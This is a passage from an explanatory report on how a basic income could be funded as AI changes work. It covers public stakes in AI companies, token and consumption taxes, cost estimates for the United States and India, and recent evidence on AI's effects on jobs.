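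A government can prevent this by keeping the shares in a public wealth fund and paying citizens only the returns. Citizens would still receive cash, though not a fixed amount. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need $300,000 per adult to match $1,000 a month.

Suppose each adult's part of such a fund is worth $100,000, and the fund's returns normally replace the 4% it pays out. In the second year, share prices fall by 40% and do not recover. The payment would fall at once if the fund pays 4% of its current value, but gradually if it pays 4% of its average value over the past five years.

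| Year | Value per adult | 4% of current value | 4% of five-year average | Fixed cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $2,400 | $3,680 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $60,000 | $2,400 | $3,040 | $4,000 |
| 6 | $60,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $4,000 |

The gradual version costs the fund about $3,200 per adult in extra withdrawals, which the table leaves out, and recipients still end up with $2,400. With fixed cash, they get $4,000 throughout and the government bears the risk. If the government relies on a capital gains tax, its revenue will also fall when share prices do, and it will have to borrow, raise other taxes or break its promise. But a government can borrow through a few bad years far more easily than most households can.

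The best argument for ownership is that shares in AI companies are a kind of insurance against losing one's job to AI. If AI takes over a great deal of work and makes these companies enormously profitable, the shares will be worth most when people most need another income. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but people will keep their jobs.

The insurance fails if competition pushes AI prices so low that developers earn little, which could happen if intelligence becomes "too cheap to meter", as Altman hopes. Workers would lose their wages, and the developers would have few profits to share. The gains would go to businesses that use AI and to their customers, so it makes sense for OpenAI's proposed fund to invest in those businesses too.

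Anyone with savings can buy this insurance privately once AI companies list on the stock market. Anthropic had just filed to list when CNBC interviewed Altman, who assumed OpenAI would eventually go public too. But people without savings can't buy shares, and they would be the first to struggle if they lost their wages.

Neither cash nor a small shareholding gives people much power. A citizen who owned one 250-millionth of a 5% stake in OpenAI could not influence what the company does. If a fund held the shares, its managers or the politicians who appoint them would cast the votes. Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money, and a 50% stake might provide both. A 5% stake would bring some money but hardly any control, although Altman said in New Delhi that people need "agency and power" as well as wealth.

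People who live on cash payments also depend on politicians, who can cut the payments after any election. Shares in a person's own name are harder to take away, because the law protects private property. Dividends from a public fund have less protection. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half.

### Whether ownership suits the AI companies

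Weeks objects that private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and argues for public legislation and progressive taxes instead. The objection applies most clearly to universal basic compute, which would give people computing power, a product OpenAI sells, instead of money.

Private cash can create the same dependence. Asia Business Daily describes the "AI Dividend", a programme that two non-profits launched in late March for workers who have lost jobs or income to AI. It started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year, and the organisers hope AI companies will help them hand out $3 million. The payments would last only as long as donors kept funding them.

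Public shareholding creates a different problem, because the government would own part of a company it regulates. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Suppose a safety agency delays a new AI model, and the company, worth $1 trillion, loses 10% of its value as a result. A 5% public stake would lose $5 billion, and voters' dividends might shrink. By giving away 5% once, AI companies could gain millions of small shareholders with a reason to oppose strict rules and higher taxes. They might also head off the 50% stake proposed by Sanders, who told Fortune that the companies' goal is "to make as much money as they can".

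Supporters of a public stake can reply that governments already have this conflict. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gets about 21 cents of each extra dollar a profitable AI company earns. A 5% stake would add about 4 cents. Governments also collect a lot of money from tobacco and still regulate it strictly. This is a good reply to worries about a small stake, although nobody receives a personal cheque from the tobacco tax and voters might defend a dividend more fiercely. With a 50% stake, the government would get about 60 cents of each dollar and would be much harder to trust as a regulator.

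The conflict would also be milder if the fund owned more than AI companies. Some safety rules would cost developers money but protect the businesses that rely on their models. A fund that invested in both, as OpenAI proposes, could offset some of its losses on developers with gains from those businesses, whereas a fund that held only donated AI shares would have no such gains.

The proposals would cost the companies' owners something too. Existing shareholders would own less of OpenAI if it gave shares to the public, and Anthropic's shareholders would pay more under the higher capital gains tax that Amodei suggests. Noema considers it reasonable to suspect that technology companies' proposals serve their own interests, but finds OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. The companies' motives will be easier to judge once they have to support or oppose a bill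 that sets tax rates. OpenAI's reported offer of shares is for up to 5%, but the passage on taxes in its April paper gives no figures.

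## What a basic income would cost in the United States and India, and who could pay

The amount that the taxes suggested by OpenAI and Amodei would have to raise depends on the cost of a basic income. Official population and budget figures are enough for a rough estimate of that cost.

### $1,000 a month for every American adult

In July 2025 the United States had 341.8 million residents, 72.0 million of them under 18, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). That leaves 269.8 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year, the amount the recipients in Texas and Illinois got, would cost $3.24 trillion. Paying children the same would add $864 billion.

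The federal government collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The gross cost of the basic income is 60% of federal revenue, or about a tenth of GDP. If the government borrowed all of it, the yearly deficit would rise from $1.99 trillion to $5.23 trillion. The deficit was $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021, when the government was paying for pandemic relief. The $12,000 basic income is about three quarters of the federal poverty line for someone who lives alone.

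The net cost would be much lower. For example, a country of five adults with the incomes below could fund the basic income with a new 20% tax on all income.

| Income | Payment | New tax at 20% | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| $150,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |
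| Together: $300,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The tax covers the five payments exactly, but $38,000 of the $60,000 is paid to people who return it in tax. The other $22,000 is a net transfer from the two richest people to the three poorest. At that ratio, the net cost of the American scheme would be about $1.19 trillion, still more than a fifth of federal revenue. These incomes are invented, though, and a country with more unequal incomes would have a higher net cost.

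The tax rate is 20% because the average income is $60,000. If the person who earns $50,000 loses her job, the average falls to $50,000 and the rate has to rise to 24%. So a basic income that depends on taxing wages costs the people still working more as more people need it. Federal revenue already has this weakness, since individual income and payroll taxes brought in 85% of it in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), and employers withheld most of that from wages.

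Replacing existing benefits would lower the net cost further. The United States has 64.6 million residents aged 65 and over, most of whom draw a Social Security pension. If the basic income replaced the first $1,000 of each monthly pension, most pensioners would gain nothing and the government would save up to $775 billion a year. Ending Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, would save even more, but an elderly or seriously ill person could not buy similar insurance for $1,000 a month.

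### What a 3% token tax would raise

How much Amodei's 3% token tax would raise depends on AI companies' revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), says the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a pace of about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* gives the same figure. A 3% tax on that revenue would raise about $3 billion a year, or $11 per American adult.

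Better revenue estimates wouldn't change the result much. In late July, Axios (2026) reported combined revenue of about $120 billion, which would bring the tax to $13 per adult. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion. These figures are for worldwide sales, so a tax on American use alone would raise less.

| Yearly AI revenue | A 3% tax raises | Per adult per year | Tax rate needed to pay everyone $12,000 |
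|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $11 | over 3,000% |
| $200 billion | $6 billion | $22 | over 1,600% |
| $3 trillion | $90 billion | $334 | 108% |
| $10.8 trillion | $324 billion | $1,200 | 30% |
| $108 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 | 3% |

The revenue in the last row is almost as much as the world produces in a year. A token tax could pay for a basic income only if AI revenue grew about a hundredfold and the government took roughly 30% of it.

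AI companies' revenue could also stop growing while AI takes over more work. If the price of tokens falls by 90% and people use five times as many, revenue halves, and so does the yield of the tax. A fixed charge per token would raise more money as use grows, but it would become a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. Thirty cents per million tokens is 3% of a $10 price and 30% of a $1 price.

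Taxing the growth that AI brings to the whole economy makes more sense, because most of it would never appear in AI companies' accounts. The United States would need 60% more federal revenue to cover the gross cost. If the economy grew by 60% and the government kept collecting the same share of it, the extra revenue would be enough, provided the government spent none of it on anything else. That growth would take about 24 years at 2% a year, or about five years at the 10% Amodei has imagined.

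But the government would collect a smaller share of the economy's income if that income moved from wages to capital. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages taxed at 30% and $40 billion is income from capital taxed at 15%. The government collects $24 billion. AI then raises output to $160 billion while wages fall to $48 billion. At the old rates the government collects $31.2 billion, only 30% more from an economy that is 60% larger. For revenue to keep up with the economy, the rate on capital would have to rise from 15% to about 21%. That increase is modest compared with a 30% token tax, which is why economists studying AI and public finance mostly examine broader taxes.

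### Taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood, the two economists who discussed the token tax in Anthropic's 2025 list, also wrote *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which considers what happens to taxes if machines can do virtually all economically valuable work. They expect AI to erode the two main things governments tax today, first income from work and later human consumption.

For the first stage they favour taxes on consumption, such as a value-added tax. American households spend a little over $20 trillion a year, so a tax of roughly 15% on all of it would cover the gross cost. A person who spends $20,000 a year would pay $3,000 in tax and keep $9,000 of her $12,000 payment. Someone who spends $80,000 would break even. Governments usually exempt things like rent and medical care. If half of all spending were exempt, the rate would have to be about 30%.

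A consumption tax also reaches people who live on dividends or inherited wealth, and companies can't avoid it by moving abroad, because their customers stay where they are. But it takes a small share of income from the people who would gain most from AI. An investor who makes $10 million and spends $500,000 of it would pay $75,000, less than 1% of her income. She would pay on the rest only if she spent it.

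In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI services that people consume, such as a tutor for a family, from AI that businesses use to produce something else, such as a drug company's search for new medicines. Taxing the drug company's AI use makes its research more expensive, and if the government also taxes the medicine, patients pay twice. A token tax on all sales would create this problem, which a value-added tax avoids by refunding businesses the tax on what they buy. The token tax would also give the drug company a reason to run its own model, since it would then buy no tokens. A tax on only the tokens that households buy would work much like an ordinary sales tax and would raise much less.

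In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves, for example to build more data centres. Taxes on what people buy may then no longer raise enough money. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems to harvesting a resource that grows, like fish in a lake.

Suppose the machines are worth $100 and grow by 10% a year because they build more machines. If people take 2% of them every year, they get $2.20 in the first year and about $19 in the thirtieth. If they take 8%, they get $8.80 in the first year but only about $12 in the thirtieth, because fewer machines are left to multiply. The best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. Someone who has just lost her job would reasonably vote for 8%, even though that might leave her grandchildren with less.

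### Taxing capital and machines

A tax on all income from capital can discourage investment, which leaves less to tax. Economists therefore often prefer to tax rents, meaning profits above the minimum investors need to go ahead. A company that would build a data centre for a return of 8% may earn 30%. If the government takes half of the extra 22 points, the company keeps 19%, so it still has reason to build.

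Investing in AI is risky, and the government can see the winners more easily than the losers. Suppose investors put $1 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $15 million, so the investors make $5 million. If the government takes half of the winner's $14 million profit, they get back only $8 million of their $10 million and would not invest again. If they can deduct the nine losses, they pay $2.5 million in tax and keep $2.5 million in profit. The tax therefore needs generous rules for deducting losses, which would delay revenue from companies that lose money for years before making a profit.

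Governments could also take shares in AI companies, as Altman has proposed in several versions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for taxes that companies pay in equity, which would give the public a stake in firms that make generative AI. If a company never makes a profit, its shares are worth little and the public gets little. Investors might find this easier to accept than a token tax, which even loss-making companies have to pay.

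Taxes on robots and automation have a longer history in economics, but many sceptics consider them hard to define, administer and justify. In a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises, a robot tax is useful only temporarily. It protects workers who are too far into their careers to retrain. Once those workers retire, the tax only makes production more expensive, because younger people have already chosen other occupations. The model supports slowing automation during the transition, but a temporary tax would be a poor way to fund a permanent payment.

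*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* examines specific harms from AI and the taxes that might address each. These taxes could be worthwhile, but they raise less money the more harm they prevent. A levy on layoffs, for example, raises nothing if employers respond by keeping their staff.

No country has paid for its welfare state with taxes like these. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that the modern income tax and the value-added tax were also new once, and that governments introduced them in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly.

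### Inflation, work and companies that can leave

Giving everyone $1,000 a month need not raise prices until the money buys nothing, though many people suspect it would. In the five-person country, the government takes as much in tax as it pays out. Total spending rises only because people who gain usually spend more of each dollar than people who lose would have spent, and businesses can meet some of that demand by producing more. The suspicion would be more reasonable if the government borrowed or printed the money while the economy had no spare capacity.

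Housing is harder, since landlords in a crowded city can raise rents without anyone building more homes. A tenant whose income doesn't depend on a local job can move somewhere cheaper, unless she has to stay to look after a sick mother. A land tax like the one Altman proposed in 2021 would at least recover part of the landlords' gain.

Vivalt and colleagues estimated that the government loses 4 cents in tax for each dollar it pays out, because people work less. On a national scale, that would be about $130 billion a year. The new 20% tax would also weaken the incentive to work, but means-tested support like Ontario's weakens it much more, and among the poorest. Until AI greatly reduces the need for human work, a government would have to be careful about raising tax rates.

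Mobile capital is the most serious of these problems for a tax on AI. A company can move its patents, on paper, to a low-tax country or build its next data centre there. To make this less attractive, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, but in early 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from its main rules.

Governments can still tax what is hard to move, such as a company's sales in the country, as in Altman's 2021 plan. Existing data centres can't leave, and a country with plenty of cheap electricity can tax new ones somewhat more heavily before builders go elsewhere. These taxes work best for a country with many customers or data centres, and the United States has both.

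### A thousand rupees a month for everyone in India

If the Indian government paid 1,000 rupees a month, about $11, to each of 1.4 billion people, children included, it would spend 16.8 trillion rupees a year. India's GDP in 2025–26 was 345.4 trillion rupees, according to *National Accounts Statistics* (2026) from the statistics ministry, MoSPI, so the gross cost would be 4.9% of GDP, half the share in the American example. The payment would also be much smaller relative to incomes. MoSPI's *Provisional Estimates of Annual Gross Domestic Product for 2025-26* (2026) put national income per person at about 240,800 rupees a year, so the payment would be 5% of the average income.

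The Indian government has less money to spend, however. PRS Legislative Research's *Budget Highlights* reports that the central government expects to receive 36.5 trillion rupees in 2026–27, not counting borrowing. The basic income would take 46% of that. The government already spends 26% of its budget on interest. According to the Reserve Bank of India, its taxes come to 11.2% of GDP, including the part it passes on to the states. To pay for the basic income through taxes, it would have to collect about 40% more.

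The gap between gross and net cost would also be smaller in India than in the United States. Only a small minority of Indians pay income tax, so the government could not easily take the money back from people who don't need it. It would have to rely on taxes on spending or cut existing programmes.

### The Economic Survey's proposal

India's finance ministry discussed a basic income in a chapter of its annual Economic Survey in early 2017. It proposed 7,620 rupees a year for each person, or 635 a month.

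India's Economic Survey for 2016–17 estimated that a basic income would cost 4.9% of GDP, assuming that 75% of the population received it. The Survey aimed to reduce poverty to 0.45% of the population, because reaching the last few people would have been prohibitively expensive. It therefore calculated how much a person poorer than all but 0.45% of Indians would need to reach the 2011–12 poverty line of 893 rupees a month. The amount was 5,400 rupees a year, or 7,620 after adjusting for inflation to 2016–17.

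That is the same percentage as 1,000 rupees a month would cost today, but today's scheme would cover everyone. Indian consumer prices have risen by roughly half since the survey, so its payment would now be about 950 rupees a month. Because the economy has grown much faster than prices, paying that amount to 75% of the population would now cost about 3.5% of GDP, which makes the survey's proposal considerably more affordable than it was then.

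The survey's main argument for paying nearly everyone was that India was bad at finding the poor. In 2011–12, subsidised food and kerosene did not reach 40% of the people in the poorest 40% of the population. The poorest districts were home to 40% of India's poor but received less than 25% of the spending on school meals.

Some of this was corruption. An official who decides which families count as poor can sell proof of poverty to families who are not. A shopkeeper who receives grain to sell at a few rupees a kilo can tell the poor that he has run out and sell it at the market price instead. The survey called targeting "a license to fraud". About 54% of the subsidised food leaked out of the system in 2004 and about 35% in 2011. Losses were lower where more people were entitled to the food, which makes sense because a shopkeeper has more to fear from cheating a whole village, including the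 schoolteacher and the policeman, than from cheating its ten poorest families.

With a universal payment, as in the Madhya Pradesh trial, nobody has to decide who is poor. The government can also send the money straight to people's bank accounts.

The case against universality is that most of the money goes to people who need it less. For the cost of 1,000 rupees for everyone, the government could pay 2,500 rupees to the poorest 40%, if it could find them. If it missed two fifths of them, as the food system did, about 230 million very poor people would get nothing. A universal 1,000 rupees would leave them much better off, but it would leave the people the government did find much worse off than the targeted payment would. The argument for universality weakens as targeting improves, which it had been doing. The survey cites a study of six states in which people who received subsidised grain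 got 92% of their entitlement in 2016.

Bank transfers can also fail to reach people. The survey reported that the Aadhaar identity system failed to recognise people in 49% of cases in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, though only 6% in Gujarat. Nearly a third of adults had no bank account, and many people lived several kilometres from the nearest place to withdraw money. Puducherry, a small territory in the south, replaced food rations with cash, went back to rations within two months, and then tried cash again. Access to banking has improved a great deal since then, but labourers whose worn fingerprints the scanner rejects can still go without, just like those whom officials leave off a list.

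Cash also exposes people to price rises. A family with a ration card gets the same amount of rice when the price doubles, whereas 1,000 rupees buys half as much. The survey predicted that market grain prices would rise if the government closed the food programme, and that cutting the rural employment programme might lower farm labourers' wages. A basic income that replaced both programmes would therefore have to pay more than they now provide.

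In response to the concern that a basic income would encourage idleness, the survey argued that the payment would be too small to live on and that rich people's heirs already receive an income without working. It cited a review of seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries, which found no significant fall in work. It also quoted Gandhi's opposition to free meals for healthy people who had not worked for them, but suggested that he might have approved of the basic income.

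### Paying for it, and what India did instead

India had about 950 central government schemes in 2016–17, which together cost around 5% of GDP, almost exactly what the basic income would cost. But these schemes included scholarships and crop insurance, and the survey warned against using a basic income to deprive the state of money for other things. It warned at least as strongly that politicians might add a basic income to the existing schemes and never be able to end it.

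The survey suggested several ways to start small. People could choose the cash in place of a benefit they already receive, so they could threaten to switch if a shopkeeper cheated them. The government could exclude people who own cars or air conditioners. Or it could begin with women, who would often have more say at home if the money were theirs. Subsidies for the middle class, such as cheap cooking gas and tax exemptions, cost about 1% of GDP, roughly enough to pay every woman in India 3,240 rupees a year. The survey admitted that ending these subsidies would be politically difficult.

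India has since moved towards cash payments for particular groups. PM-KISAN, which started in 2019, pays landowning farming families 6,000 rupees a year. The Wire's *Budget 2026-27* gives the scheme's allocation as 635 billion rupees, less than 4% of what the universal payment would cost. Farm labourers who own no land get nothing, though they are usually poorer than the farmers who employ them. Maharashtra and several other states now pay women monthly sums. Most of these schemes have income limits, so officials again decide who qualifies.

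### Profits in America, lost jobs in India

None of this would help India much if the income from AI is earned abroad. Suppose a bank in Ohio pays an Indian company $10 million a year to maintain its software, then switches to an American AI service that does the work for $2 million. India loses $10 million a year in exports, along with the income tax on the programmers' salaries and the sales tax on what they used to buy. The AI company gains $2 million in revenue and the bank gains $8 million in profit, both in the United States. A 3% token tax would raise $60,000, which would go to the American government. India has nothing to tax because the buyer, the seller and the work are all in another country.

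*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2021 warning by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour and widen the gap between countries. India's IT industry is one of the most successful examples of such a strategy. If AI replaces much of it, India will need more income support while collecting less tax.

The Indian government can tax AI that Indians use. If a bank in Mumbai bought AI from abroad, the government could tax the purchase, as it does with other foreign digital services. From 2020 it also charged foreign online businesses 2% of some of their revenue. The United States objected and threatened tariffs, and India dropped the charge in 2024. A new Indian tax on American AI companies would probably meet the same resistance.

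How much India loses also depends on the price of AI. If competition keeps prices low, Indian farmers, hospitals and small businesses get most of the benefit, and the government can tax the growth at home. If a few companies can charge high prices, more of the money goes to their shareholders. Low prices would reduce the revenue from a token tax but may well be better for India.

American taxes are unlikely to fill the gap. The public funds that Altman and Sanders now propose are for Americans, as Altman's earlier plans were. A 3% tax on the whole generative AI market, shared equally among everyone in the world, would give each person less than a dollar a year. Korinek and Lockwood also assess windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Such a promise could include people in other countries, whom American voters have little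 reason to put first. But the company could decide who benefits, and it would have a strong motive to try to escape the promise once it had made the profits.

India could instead buy shares in AI companies, so that it gains when they do. A fund that distributes 4% of its value each year would need 420 trillion rupees, more than India's GDP, to pay everyone 1,000 rupees a month. A fund a tenth of that size would cost 12% of GDP and pay 100 rupees a month. India would also have to buy the shares before investors expect AI to take over the work of Indian programmers, because the price will then reflect that expectation.

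## Jobs and the political response up to December 2026

In May 2025 Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later the American rate was 4.0%. Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred (Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*). The best-known evidence that AI has begun to hurt some workers comes from payroll records and concerns people at the very start of their careers.

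### Young workers in payroll records

In August 2025, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

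Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the data to June 2026. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served throughout. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19% less than 110. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The original 13% came from a different calculation.)

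Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude models, with no similar pattern where people mostly use Claude for help. The gap also remains when technology companies are excluded, so it is not just the aftermath of their hiring spree during the pandemic.

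The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. It is unclear which figure is better. The smaller one is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

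*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another objection, that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Exposed jobs for young people boomed early in the pandemic, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that about 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since then only reversed that boom. The other 17 points took these jobs below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal would not explain.

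I would worry more about the sample.

ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The margin of error for the 2.2-point gap includes zero.

### Studies that found little or no effect

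Fairlie and Wu studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in the government's monthly household survey. They chose the summer of 2026 because most graduates start looking for work in summer, and because AI might by then have become common enough at work to matter. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the researchers still found no significant increase in 2026.

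The Budget Lab at Yale measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises the original study, which found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

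These findings could all be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but now works in a coffee shop is counted neither in the exposed occupation nor among the unemployed. If a bank hires two experienced analysts instead of two beginners, the mix of occupations stays the same.

The effect on young workers is also easy to miss in the totals. The latest version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) estimates that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for a typical difference between occupations in how much their exposure to AI had grown. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in exposed occupations, so an 8% fall among them would lower total employment there by about 2%. The paper's estimate for all ages is close to that, but its margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

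A relative decline in employment does not necessarily mean that anyone lost a job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative shortfall of about 12% in the national household survey, but the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed while employment grew for other workers.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the link between AI and junior hiring is explained by remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

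A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that 1.5 million American white-collar jobs were "missing", according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would have been if the 2005–19 trend had continued. But there is no particular reason it should have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes of the gap.

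Together, the studies make it fairly likely that young people have fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, and quite possible that AI is part of the reason. They do not show displacement on a scale that would call for paying everyone. They also point to a weakness in existing support, because unemployment insurance does little for people who have never had a job.

### Jobs in the United States and India

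American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Counting all of those people as unemployed would put the unemployment rate at about 4.6%, still far below Amodei's range. Many people also leave the labour force for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

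Layoffs are rare, but hiring is also weak. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Goldman Sachs calls this a "low-hire, low-fire" market and expects it to last another year before AI displaces more workers. Even without AI, such a market is hard on school leavers and graduates, though comfortable for people who already have jobs.

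AI is also creating some jobs for now. Rainey attributes part of November's gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to investment in AI, though factories may need fewer of these workers once companies have built their data centres.

Hiring at India's big IT companies has picked up. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The improvement looks larger than it is because Tata Consultancy Services was laying off nearly 20,000 people in 2025. Together the five employ well over a million people, so the additions increased their workforce by only about 1%. Infosys, which Nilekani chairs, had just 551 more employees in September than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition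 Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

The age pattern in India seems to be the reverse of the American one. New graduates made up 60–65% of the net increase at the five companies. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that people with five to 12 years of experience in software maintenance and manual testing were losing jobs faster than companies were replacing them. She said AI is reducing the need for routine work in these roles, and the people who lose them may lack the skills for the new AI and cybersecurity jobs. Perhaps Indian companies keep hiring graduates because they are cheap and easy to train in new tools. If so, young workers are safer only where they cost much less than experienced ones.

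Another analyst, Gaurav Vasu, said staff numbers were still growing roughly in line with revenue. If AI were already doing much of the work, revenue should be growing noticeably faster than staff numbers, unless the companies were passing the savings on to clients as lower prices.

### Freelance projects that AI can finish

Over the same period, AI agents improved much faster than these employment figures changed. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do on their own. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's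 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the progress comes from better software around the models, such as a second agent in the July tests that played a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction.

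A sixteenfold rise in the success rate need not have close to a sixteenfold effect on jobs. The index's projects are worth about $600 on average. Suppose an AI attempt costs $100, checking it costs another $50, and the client hires a freelancer for $600 whenever the AI fails.

| AI success rate | AI attempt and check | Freelancer after failures | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $150 | $585 | $735 |
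| 16.1% (July 2026) | $150 | $503 | $653 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $150 | $352 | $502 |

In the first two cases, the client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. AI starts to save money at a success rate of 25%, so under these assumptions, all the progress up to July would not have affected freelancers' work. Above that rate, each improvement could take projects away from them. The costs of the attempt and the check are invented, but many employers face a similar threshold, and they may be close to it even if no jobs have been lost yet.

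### Why employment moves more slowly

Most employees do a mixture of tasks rather than selling separate projects, and some of these tasks are hard to hand over. The research group Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so someone would still need to find what they got wrong. In a later test that included Fable 5.2, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

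Even when AI can do a job, the employer has to notice that it can, reorganise the work and accept responsibility for its mistakes. In New Delhi, Amodei said that companies adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. Lichtenberg also cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who thinks managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having someone to boss around or share the blame. Managers may continue to do this for years in a profitable company with no pressing need to cut costs.

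Companies that cut back can often avoid layoffs. At Infosys's IT services business, 12.7% of staff left voluntarily in the year to September. A company with that rate could shrink by about an eighth in a year by not replacing employees who leave. The people affected would be applicants who never got an offer, and they don't appear in layoff figures.

A recession could speed up job losses from AI. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that automation disrupts employment mostly in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. He estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. The labour economist Guy Berger expects severe disruption for some workers but not lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he predicts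 a long series of changes, some sudden, that reach different occupations at different times.

The payroll data end in June 2026, before any agent had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so they provide little evidence of how agents this capable will affect employment.

### Governments and income support

No country is known to have adopted a universal basic income in response to AI. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state, began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, but it did so to help with the cost of living.

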